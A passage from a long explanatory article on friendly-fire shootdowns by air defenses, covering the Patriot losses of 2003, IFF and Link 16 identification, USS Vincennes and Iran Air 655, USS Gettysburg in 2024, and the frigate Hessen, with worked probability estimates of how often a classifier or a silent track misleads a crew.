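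The criteria described so far are written by people. A learned classifier would instead derive its criteria from many labeled examples of tracks. The 2003 inquiries describe written criteria, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, mentions greater use of artificial intelligence among the remedies that developers were pursuing for Patriot's classification errors. By 2026, makers of counter-drone sensors were advertising learned classifiers. Drones suit this approach because a company can fly hundreds of them past its sensor to collect examples. Real attacks by ballistic or anti-radiation missiles provide far fewer examples. A crew also cannot narrow a learned classifier for one war by typing in a new speed range.

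### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003 (March 22 in Greenwich Mean Time, the date most accounts use), two Royal Air Force Tornado attack jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

The battery that fired was near Camp Doha, and its main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. It had engaged a ballistic missile the day before, and its newly trained operators were watching up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal (2004) reported. The Tornado appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no reply and fired.

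The Ministry of Defence found that the Tornado's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the descent began. McCarthy describes the maneuver as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives. FlightGlobal put the engagement at a range of 25 km. A straight line from 17,938 feet down to a radar at that distance slopes at about 12 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for a normal airliner approach. A jet descending steeply toward the battery would have looked, for a while, like something aimed at it.

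The criteria were broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met them. A worldwide library is understandable because the Army sends Patriot batteries all over the world and cannot know years ahead whom they will face, but someone has to narrow it on arrival. No one told the crew to do so, although McCarthy points out that the battalion could have passed them narrower criteria by voice and the crew could have entered them by hand.

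Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, thought breadth was an insufficient explanation. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he compared the Tornado with HARM, an American anti-radiation missile that flies at about twice the speed of sound, or about 600 m/s. The Tornado was very unlikely to have been flying faster than about 250 m/s, and Postol wanted the Army to explain how its software had confused the two. His question is fair, but the Ministry of Defence did not publish the ranges needed to answer it. Some radar-homing weapons are propeller-driven drones, which are slower than any jet. If all radar-homing weapons were in one class in the library, the minimum speed for that class could have been well below the Tornado's.

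According to the inquiry, a working transponder would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but investigators found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any IFF query during the mission. They thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and found that certain power failures might trigger no warning in the cockpit. Without a warning, the aircrew would not have known to follow the procedure for flying home without IFF.

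The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. This probably explains why they had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used and that might have given them a second way to recognize the jet. They also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The other Tornado had a working transponder, according to The Cove, and a crew who knew the two jets were flying as a pair would have had good reason to doubt the missile symbol. McCarthy doubts the relay could have helped once the symbol appeared, because voice messages took too long to pass through it.

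Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but a crew could fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defense on their own authority. The mistaken library match therefore put the track in a class that the crew were allowed to shoot at. With no data link and no IFF response, the crew's own doubts were the only check before launch that did not depend on the library.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than one, according to FlightGlobal. The three minutes given in some accounts seems to cover a longer interval. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification of the aircraft to its destruction, and also puts the decision itself at about one minute. Part of the difference is the interceptor's flight, which would take 25 seconds to cover 25 km at an assumed average of 1,000 m/s. The crew presumably spent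 the remaining minute and a half noticing the track, following it and repeating the IFF query.

If the crew had waited briefly, the jet might have survived. The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraq's, and did not focus on recognizing false alarms.

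### Two findings about one crew

US Central Command, which ran the war, seems to have reached a milder verdict. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and were not negligent. They blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification.

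Both investigations found that the crew had complied with the rules, but they drew different conclusions from that. Central Command's public finding mostly clears the people and points to a broken part in the aircraft. The British inquiry treated the broken part as one of several contributing factors, and also faulted the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and air routes planned without regard to where the Patriots were. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

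The British account is more useful for judging the limits. Among thousands of flights, some transponders will fail, so limits that depend on every transponder working are not safe. If a crew can follow every rule and still kill two allies, compliance is weak evidence that the rules were good. In Central Command's favor, a repaired transponder would certainly have saved this aircraft, whereas nobody outside the program can tell how much narrower the criteria would have had to be to save it.

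Postol doubted even the account of the transponder. He inferred from the British summary that the battery's data recorder had not been running, which would leave the crew's word as the only evidence that they queried the Tornado properly. But McCarthy cites the battery's recorder to support the finding that no reply came. The summary reports that the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout the engagement but does not explain how investigators established this.

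### The F-16 that fired back

On March 24, a Patriot battery locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* (FlightGlobal dates the incident to March 25). The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile, which disabled the Patriot radar but hurt no one. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, suggested that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

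Fighters carry a threat library too. A warning receiver compares incoming radar signals with stored signatures and shows the pilot a label. A pilot who believes a missile is about to launch has even less time to question the label than a Patriot crew does. An American anti-radiation missile thus hit a Patriot radar within two days of the Tornado's loss.

### The loss of the F/A-18

On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter flown by Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala, while it and another F/A-18 were returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. This time the aircraft was labeled on the screen as a ballistic missile.

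According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified its command center, which gave the track the same label. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The operators became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed.

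The strength of that agreement as evidence depends on why each battery was wrong. Suppose that each of two batteries mislabels one aircraft in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will mislabel the same aircraft only once in a million cases, so a second report is strong confirmation. If a common fault causes the errors, both may mislabel the same aircraft in nearly one case in 1,000, and the second report adds almost no evidence.

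Several experts suspected a common fault. Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that closely spaced batteries were picking up each other's radar signals and generating false targets, which the computers associated with real aircraft nearby. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a research group, added that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriots so close together. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied both losses for the service, also attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. He goes further than Central Command and holds that the track was never White's jet and that there was no object where the computer showed a missile. In his account, the interceptor flew out, switched on its own seeker, failed to find a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

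If Hawley is right, a more accurate description of aircraft in the library would not have helped, because the computer was not tracking an aircraft. A limit on how far the interceptor could search from its predicted target might have helped. Postol similarly argued that interceptors should search only a small area, and that in both losses they had changed course considerably to reach the jets.

The launch came from a misunderstanding about a safeguard. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On April 2 the officer in charge at the command center ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode and a matching track was already on the screen, the first available launcher fired. Central Command's summary, as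 quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report rehosted by NBC News Clone, found that the command center had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, though for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Central Command decided that disciplinary action was not warranted.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported from unnamed Army sources that a display of track data would have shown the crew whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone could look. The symbol on the crew's screen also had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself, which made it unusually convincing. Another battery, about 100 miles farther south, then saw the symbol for White's wingman change to a ballistic missile. Its officers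 had more time, examined the flight data despite an order to launch, and did not fire. The next day, the first battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once, but its crew no longer trusted the display and did not fire.

These details are hard to confirm because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. They do fit what he observed as a reporter with the battalion before the invasion. He saw false missile tracks in Kuwait, and once watched a Raytheon employee burst into a command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot at what proved to be a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army report, posted online by mistake, described false tracks at a battery in Jordan that units in Kuwait had not been told about. Hawley found that operational tests had exposed Patriot's classification errors before the war, but software upgrades had not fully fixed them and the information had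 not reached crew training.

### Why a rare error was not rare enough

In the public summary of its review, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. The board also listed three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, Patriot, Aegis and the airborne radar planes shared much less data than commanders tended to assume, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but crews in Iraq faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights.

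That last comparison matters a great deal, because the reliability of a match depends on how many friendly and hostile objects there are to match. Let F be the number of friendly flights, p the chance that a flight falsely matches, M the number of real missiles and d the share of them that the system detects. The share of matches that are friendly is then

F × p / (F × p + M × d)

In a hypothetical campaign with 20,000 friendly flights and 10 missiles, a library that detects 95 percent of missiles would correctly match 9.5 on average. If it also mistook 1 friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would add an average of 4 false matches. About 30 percent of the missile symbols shown to crews would then be friendly aircraft, even though a tester would find that the system classified about 99.98 percent of flights correctly. Reducing the false matches to 1 friendly flight in 50,000 would leave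 an average of 0.4, or about 4 percent of all matches.

The figures from the real campaign were similar. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but US batteries made only 11 engagements, so the two lost aircraft were a considerable share of their targets.

The figures look worse for anti-radiation missiles alone. These missiles are usually launched from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. If M is zero, every match is a mistake, however good the library is. On the third night of the war, the crew near Camp Doha could not have known that Iraq would send up no aircraft. By April there was much stronger reason to doubt any such match.

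A single flight can also produce more than one false match with a threat library. The Defense Science Board noted that with about 60 batteries in the field, possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If each flight offers 50 separate chances of a false match (again an invented number), limiting false matches to 1 flight in 50,000 requires an error rate of no more than 1 in 2.5 million observations.

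Demonstrating a rate that low before a war is very difficult. As a rule of thumb, testers who see no errors in n trials can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1 flight in 50,000 falsely matches would therefore take about 150,000 flights without an error, more than three times as many as the coalition flew in the campaign. Replaying recorded air traffic through the software could provide enough trials, but the recordings would have to include the dives, dead transponders and radar interference that caused the trouble.

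### What changed, and what tighter criteria cost

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, adding protections such as safe return corridors for aircraft, connecting air defenses better, and giving operators more control over each engagement. In the short term, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radio links at battalion level and software to better identify, classify and correlate tracks. A later software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, addressed many of the problems from the war. Instructors added similar incidents to crew training and taught operators how to query the computer's labels.

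The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check by challenge and reply after every takeoff, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The RAF planned to fit newer IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007. The U.S. Army's *Patriot force halfway thru major modernization* describes a more recent Patriot upgrade that lets operators request extra identification data about a target.

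These changes did not remove the problem. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. In 2015, twelve years after the Tornado's loss, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, was still recommending that the Army test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types and conduct a flight test against an anti-radiation missile.

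Retuning a library also has drawbacks. When testers tried an intermediate release, Build 6.5, in about 2010, DOT&E found that performance had improved against some types of threat and worsened against others. In the invented campaign, suppose that the narrower criteria that cut false matches to 1 in 50,000 also cut detection from 95 to 80 percent. Friendly matches fall from 4 to 0.4, but missed missiles rise from 0.5 to 2. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the missiles would hit. The Scud that got through at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 people, many more than the crew of a Tornado, so wide criteria are easier to justify for ballistic missiles than for anti-radiation missiles that the enemy may not have.

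An average detection rate also hides the worst case. Criteria that fit Iraq's known weapons may detect all of those but miss nearly all weapons of a type that Iraq had modified or bought in secret. In the F-16 incident, for example, a Patriot with a library restricted to Iraqi anti-radiation missiles, as the British inquiry in effect wanted, might not have recognized the American missile that disabled its radar.

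Keeping two sets of criteria would soften the choice, with a narrow set that permits a shot and a broad set that only raises an alert. With the numbers above, the broad set would produce about four false alerts in 20,000 flights, which is a small burden. But a crew would have perhaps a minute after each alert to find out what the object was, and the battery near Camp Doha had no data link it could use to ask.

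## Friend-or-foe rules and what happens when identification fails

Crews rely mainly on identification friend or foe (IFF) to determine whose aircraft or missile they are tracking, because a match with a threat library does not establish who it belongs to. Friendly aircraft sometimes fail to answer IFF queries, so every air defense also needs a rule for tracks that do not reply.

### How IFF works

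The ship or battery has an interrogator, usually with its antenna on or beside the radar's. The interrogator sends a short group of pulses at 1,030 MHz. The spacing between two of the pulses tells the aircraft's transponder which kind of answer to give: 5 microseconds (µs) requests a Mode 2 code, for instance, and 8 µs a Mode 3 code. The transponder waits a fixed 3 µs and then replies at 1,090 MHz with pulses that spell out the code. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing of the reply, and the total delay t gives its distance:

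R = c × (t − 3 µs) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 m/µs, so a reply that arrives after 403 µs came from 60 km away. The computer then looks for a track near that bearing and distance and attaches the reply to it. The transponder doesn't have the ship's track numbers, so the computer has to infer the match from position. This usually works, but the computer can attach the reply to the wrong track or to none.

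| Mode | Users | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | Two-digit code, 32 possibilities |
| 2 | Military | Four-digit code, often particular to one aircraft |
| 3 (also called A) | Civil and military | Four-digit code from air traffic control |
| C | Civil and military | Altitude |
| S | Mostly civil | The aircraft's permanent address, with altitude and other data |
| 4 | Military | Correct answer to an encrypted challenge |
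| 5 | Military | As Mode 4 with newer encryption, and optionally identity and position |

Each digit in a four-digit code runs from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes, and anyone with a suitable transponder can send any of them. Modes 4 and 5 are much harder to imitate because the interrogator sends an encrypted challenge, and only a transponder with the current secret key can work out the right answer. Mode 5 also ties each exchange to the time of day, so an enemy gains little by recording a reply and playing it back. But encryption adds another way for a friendly aircraft to fail identification, because a working transponder will not give a valid reply if the ground crew has loaded an expired key.

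### What a reply shows and what silence shows

A valid Mode 4 or 5 reply is close to proof that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Let r be the chance that a friendly aircraft's reply appears on its track on the crew's display, and q the chance that a valid reply appears on an enemy aircraft's track. A reply multiplies the odds that the aircraft is friendly by r / q, while silence multiplies them by (1 − r) / (1 − q).

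Suppose, for illustration, that a friendly aircraft gives a valid reply with probability r = 0.98 and a hostile one with probability q = 0.001. A reply then multiplies the odds that the aircraft is friendly by 980, and silence cuts them to about a fiftieth. If there are 100 friendly aircraft in the area for every hostile one, a silent track is still about twice as likely to be a friend as an enemy.

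The value of r depends on the equipment at both ends. A failed transponder, the likely reason for the Tornado's silence in 2003, affects one aircraft. A fault in the ship's interrogator or computer can make every friendly aircraft in range appear silent at once. If such a fault loses half of all replies, r falls to 0.49 and silence only about halves the odds that a track is friendly. At starting odds of 100 to 1, a silent track is then still about 51 times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. If the fault loses every reply, silence does not help distinguish friend from enemy. A crew unaware of the fault will still interpret each silent track as if r were 0.98.

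Airliners cannot pass the encrypted test because they do not carry the military keys. They can send a civil code, Mode 3, but other aircraft can send it too. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) called Mode 3 the least reliable mode. Iranian military aircraft had used Modes 1, 2 and 3 over the Persian Gulf and had at times followed commercial air routes.

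### Link 16, corridors, warnings and emissions

Crews therefore look for other evidence. On Link 16, each friendly participant regularly sends its own position and identity in a precise participant location and identification (PPLI) message. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an article on a naval history blog, explains that the aircraft sends this information automatically, without the pilot having to speak. A position report is strong evidence of a friend, but it is missing whenever the network is down or the aircraft has no terminal, so its absence, like IFF silence, does not show that an aircraft is hostile.

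Air defense crews can use an aircraft's position in an air corridor as evidence of its identity. Commanders can give their own aircraft a return route and tell the crews to expect friendly aircraft there, and airliners have published airways. But a hostile pilot can fly along either. Eighteen commercial routes crossed the Persian Gulf in 1988 and covered at least half of its navigable waters, so being inside one did little to distinguish an airliner from other aircraft.

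A crew can also call the aircraft on the radio. An answer or a turn away may resolve the doubt, but a pilot who doesn't answer may be hostile, busy or on another frequency. Warnings also carry some risk. On June 8, 1988, a British Airways flight near Dubai turned on the orders of the frigate USS Halyburton, which brought it into a near miss with another civil aircraft.

Emissions can show that an aircraft is hostile, which the other three kinds of evidence rarely do. If a ship's receivers pick up the homing radar of an anti-ship missile, the crew has a positive reason to fire. A lack of emissions is again weaker evidence, because fighter pilots can leave their radars off and some missiles do not use one.

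### Two rules for an unidentified track

A crew has to turn this evidence into a rule. It can fire either on any threatening track that nobody has shown to be friendly, or only on a track that someone has shown to be hostile, for instance because it emits a missile's signals or has just attacked. Commanders can set the first rule with the standing order "weapons free" and the second with "weapons tight". The condition "no valid friendly reply to IFF" in the invented envelope at the start is a rule of the first type.

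The rules differ most when equipment fails. Suppose a friendly aircraft can be identified by IFF, which fails 2 percent of the time, by Link 16, which fails 5 percent of the time, or by staying in the return corridor, which 10 percent of pilots fail to do. If the failures are independent, all three occur together on 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 of flights, or 1 in 10,000. If Link 16 goes down completely and IFF loses half its replies, the figure rises to 0.5 × 1 × 0.10, or 1 in 20, which is 500 times higher. If the rule is to fire on anything not shown to be friendly, each fault enlarges the engagement envelope without anyone changing a setting, but if the rule is to fire only on targets shown to be hostile, a fault in the receivers shrinks the envelope and lets missiles through.

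Which rule makes sense depends on what the crew might hit by mistake. If p is the chance that a track is hostile, L the loss from letting an attacker through, and F the loss from shooting a friend or neutral, firing does less harm on average when

p > F / (F + L)

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. This example sets L at 37 lives, counts only lives, and assumes that an attacker who gets through always succeeds. If the only other possibility is a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold for firing is 2/39, or about 5 percent. The silent track in the earlier example had a one in three chance of being hostile, so a crew with no time to learn more would fire. If the other possibility is an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is 290/327, or about 89 percent, and the same crew should hold fire. This calculation is much too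 crude for a real decision, but it shows why firing on anything not shown to be friendly can be defensible in a war zone that civil traffic has left, and is a very bad rule under an airway.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded Aegis's measurements second by second and many of the operators' button presses, but not those at the captain's console.

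The tapes show an airliner on an ordinary flight. It took off at 10:17 a.m., 27 minutes late, and climbed steadily within its airway. The only IFF code Aegis received from it was 6760 in Mode 3, which the control tower had assigned. The first of two missiles hit the aircraft seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar detected it, when it was 8 nautical miles from the ship at 13,500 feet and still climbing toward its assigned 14,000.

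Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats throughout those minutes. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civil airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator labeled it "unknown-assumed enemy", a default label for aircraft coming from there, which required no evidence about the particular flight.

The identification supervisor then made the best-known mistake in the case. He sent IFF queries from a separate control box, which accepted replies only from a chosen area, its range gate. When he selected the new track on his display, the box placed the gate over it, near the airfield. The gate did not move with the track, but he left the track selected for almost 90 seconds. At about 300 knots, the airliner would have flown about 7.5 nautical miles (14 km) in that time. A reply from the airliner would by then have taken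 about 490 µs to arrive, but the box was still set to accept replies that took about 583 µs, the delay from the airfield about 87 km from the ship.

It displayed code 1100 in Mode 2. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code, and the supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Fogarty concluded that the reply had probably come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. An aircraft on the ground at that distance would normally be below the horizon, but a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio waves that morning and carrying them further than usual. Fogarty also noted that a second Iranian aircraft was sending code 11 in Mode 1, which is easy to confuse with 1100 in Mode 2. But that aircraft took off at about the time the missiles left the ship, roughly four minutes after the supervisor's report, so it can explain only later sightings.

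The main Aegis computer did not make this error, because it matched each IFF reply to a track by position. It never held a Mode 2 (military) code for Flight 655. The ship's two IFF displays therefore disagreed, and the crew believed the one showing the military code. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator accepted that code because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both military and civil codes, so the civil code on the other display did not seem to contradict it. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen the senior officers were watching.

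The rest of the evidence did little to correct the label. Officers had the airline timetable, but the flight was late. The airliner was within its airway, which extended 10 nautical miles on each side of the centerline, but it was about 3.4 miles off the center, which Captain Will Rogers thought unusual for an airliner. One of the ship's displays showed the airway as a single line, slightly too far west, which probably made it harder to judge whether an aircraft was inside it.

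The crew also radioed warnings on two emergency frequencies. On the military frequency, which an airliner would not normally monitor, they addressed an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14". On the civil frequency, they called an "unidentified aircraft" and gave its course, speed and altitude. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring that frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centers. Even if the pilot had heard the call, he might not have realized it was for him. Fogarty recommended that future warnings include the aircraft's Mode 3 code, which a pilot can check against his own transponder.

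The ship's receivers picked up no signal from the aircraft, neither an F-14's radar nor the weather radar of an Airbus. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, and they had agreed, provided that he warned the aircraft first. At 20 miles he waited because no emissions supported the F-14 label. But he also knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off, so the lack of signals did not rule out firing later.

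In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator, one of the operators in the combat information center, began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also raised a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had misread the range, which was falling, as the altitude. The large screen could not display live altitude, so the senior officers could check his reports only on a smaller display. The officer advising Rogers had one directly in front of him, and later said he had trusted the people making the reports.

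An officer stood up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Eighteen miles away on the frigate USS Sides, operators worked out that the aircraft was probably an airliner carrying pilgrims, though the officer they told did not recall hearing this. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his own ship.

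People alone decided to fire. Rogers turned the firing key about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about which errors had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He also denied that the misplaced IFF reading was a critical error. Without it, he argued, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right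 to suspect an attack until someone proved otherwise, and that no such proof arrived.

If Crowe is right, the default label did more harm than the IFF mistake. It turned the rule into "fire on anything not shown to be friendly", and an airliner had almost no way to show that it was. By Crowe's reasoning, an attacker could also have sent a civil code and flown in an airway, so neither counted as proof. Replying to the warnings or turning away would have helped, but only if the pilot had heard them. Crist's emphasis on the descent is also persuasive, because a steady climb was the one available sign that an attacking pilot would find hard to fake. A correct altitude report would at least have given Rogers a reason to wait a little longer.

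The crew's recent experience gave it reason to be suspicious. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic control center in one week, but most flew high or came from friendly countries, so crews had no need to challenge them. A low aircraft climbing out of Iran fit neither description, and it looked military to a crew that remembered the challenges.

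Fogarty's main proposal was that the United States presume aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran were no threat if they stayed above 25,000 feet. An airway only 123 nautical miles long leaves little room to climb that high, so he suggested that airliners climb and descend over land. This would have made crews' decisions easier, but it would also have put much of the burden of proof on the airlines. Fogarty also asked the Navy to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track, to allow altitude on the large screen, and to write a fleet-wide matrix for identifying aircraft in crowded skies. He suggested that some target drones in exercises fly like airliners and send civil codes, so that crews would have to practice holding fire.

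### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser fired on aircraft it had failed to identify, this time from its own strike group. USS Gettysburg was the air defense commander for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships with drones and missiles. At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time on December 21, 2024 (already December 22 locally), Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet returning to the carrier.

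The cruiser had sailed with the group of ships and aircraft it was protecting on only 7 of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and rejoined it three days before the shootdown. A group official told investigators that joint training had been too rushed to retry anything that did not work, Marine Corps Times reported.

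Both of the main ways to recognize a friend on Gettysburg had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 kept dropping out, and IFF faults came and went. Sometimes the display showed old replies or omitted Mode 5 replies. At other times the system failed to match IFF data with the network that combines tracks from different ships' radars. When that happens, a friendly aircraft's correct reply can reach the ship without being attached to any track, so the aircraft appears not to have answered. This differs from the error on Vincennes, where one aircraft's reply was attributed to another.

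The American carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. Gettysburg's officers had not helped plan them, and not every unit had received the air wing's plan for air defense. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis hit back with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to shoot them down. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. It also meant the number of friendly aircraft in the air and their return times no longer matched what people on the ship had expected.

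The radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar. Gettysburg was recovering its own helicopter and had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagement. The crew therefore probably had less tracking history to work with, and a jet they have followed for 50 km is easier to recognize than one that first appears close in. As the jets returned, a new watch took over in the combat information center. The incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025).

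They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. When two Super Hornets appeared on their displays tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", the watch took them for cruise missiles. In terms of the earlier odds, the operators thought r was high when it was low, and they wrongly thought no friendly aircraft were still in the air. If both beliefs had been true, a silent track approaching the carrier would very likely have been a missile.

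The crew of the first jet, fitted out as a tanker, saw the launch and at first assumed the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned toward them, they ejected, and both survived. The crew of a second Super Hornet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot lit the afterburners and considered ejecting, but waited another second. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

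The carrier group's command staff had its first sign of trouble when the group's lawyer noticed a friendly symbol on what had been a missile track. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." An order to cease fire, hold fire or break off was a quick way to stop the shooting, but the battle watch captain, the staff officer on duty, gave none of these for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so even a prompt order would have been too late for the first jet and perhaps for the second, but the delay mattered more for the third. The Navy also has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. Some calls to cease fire did go out that night, but they were unheard or ignored.

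Investigators held the captain responsible. They found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. According to The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. Speed may have been one of them. If the first jet had already slowed to around 140 knots for landing, it was flying at well under half the speed of a typical anti-ship cruise missile. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

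The Navy removed the names and penalties from the version it released in December 2025. Marine Corps Times reports that Hodges was relieved in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, which would make it a routine change of command.

### The repairs that followed

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the loss to a lack of joint training, cohesion in the group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials stressed that the shootdown and the deployment's three other accidents were all preventable.

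The full investigation and the officers who briefed reporters gave equipment a much larger role. The War Zone reported that the Navy found the software problem behind the IFF failures on ships other than Gettysburg, including some that were not cruisers, and one officer described it as "across the board". More than 30 US surface warships had by then fought in the region, so other crews may well have been relying on systems with the same fault. By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. Officials said the software repairs were still in progress, a year after the shootdown.

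Better software should raise r but cannot bring it to 1, so crews will still need to know when their own equipment is losing replies. The simplest protection would be a rule that when IFF or Link 16 is unreliable, a missing reply does not count against a track and the crew needs positive evidence of hostility before firing. But Link 16 failed on a night of real missile attacks, and a crew that waits for such evidence may not get it in time. A more modest rule would have the watch officer announce the state of IFF at each change of watch and before each shot. On Gettysburg, this would have taken a few seconds and could have informed the new operators of the state of IFF, which was what they most needed to know.

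Trainers could also practice such failures ashore. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) describes a model of an air defense team that includes the operators' skill and fatigue and the condition of equipment such as IFF and data links. The program logs every event, so an instructor can trace a wrong identification to the sequence of errors that led to it.

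### The German frigate Hessen

On February 27, 2024, ten months before the Gettysburg shootdown, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a US MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Red Sea. Both missed, and the drone continued its mission. The ship had just arrived to protect merchant ships from the Houthis. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German report that the drone was flying with its transponder off.

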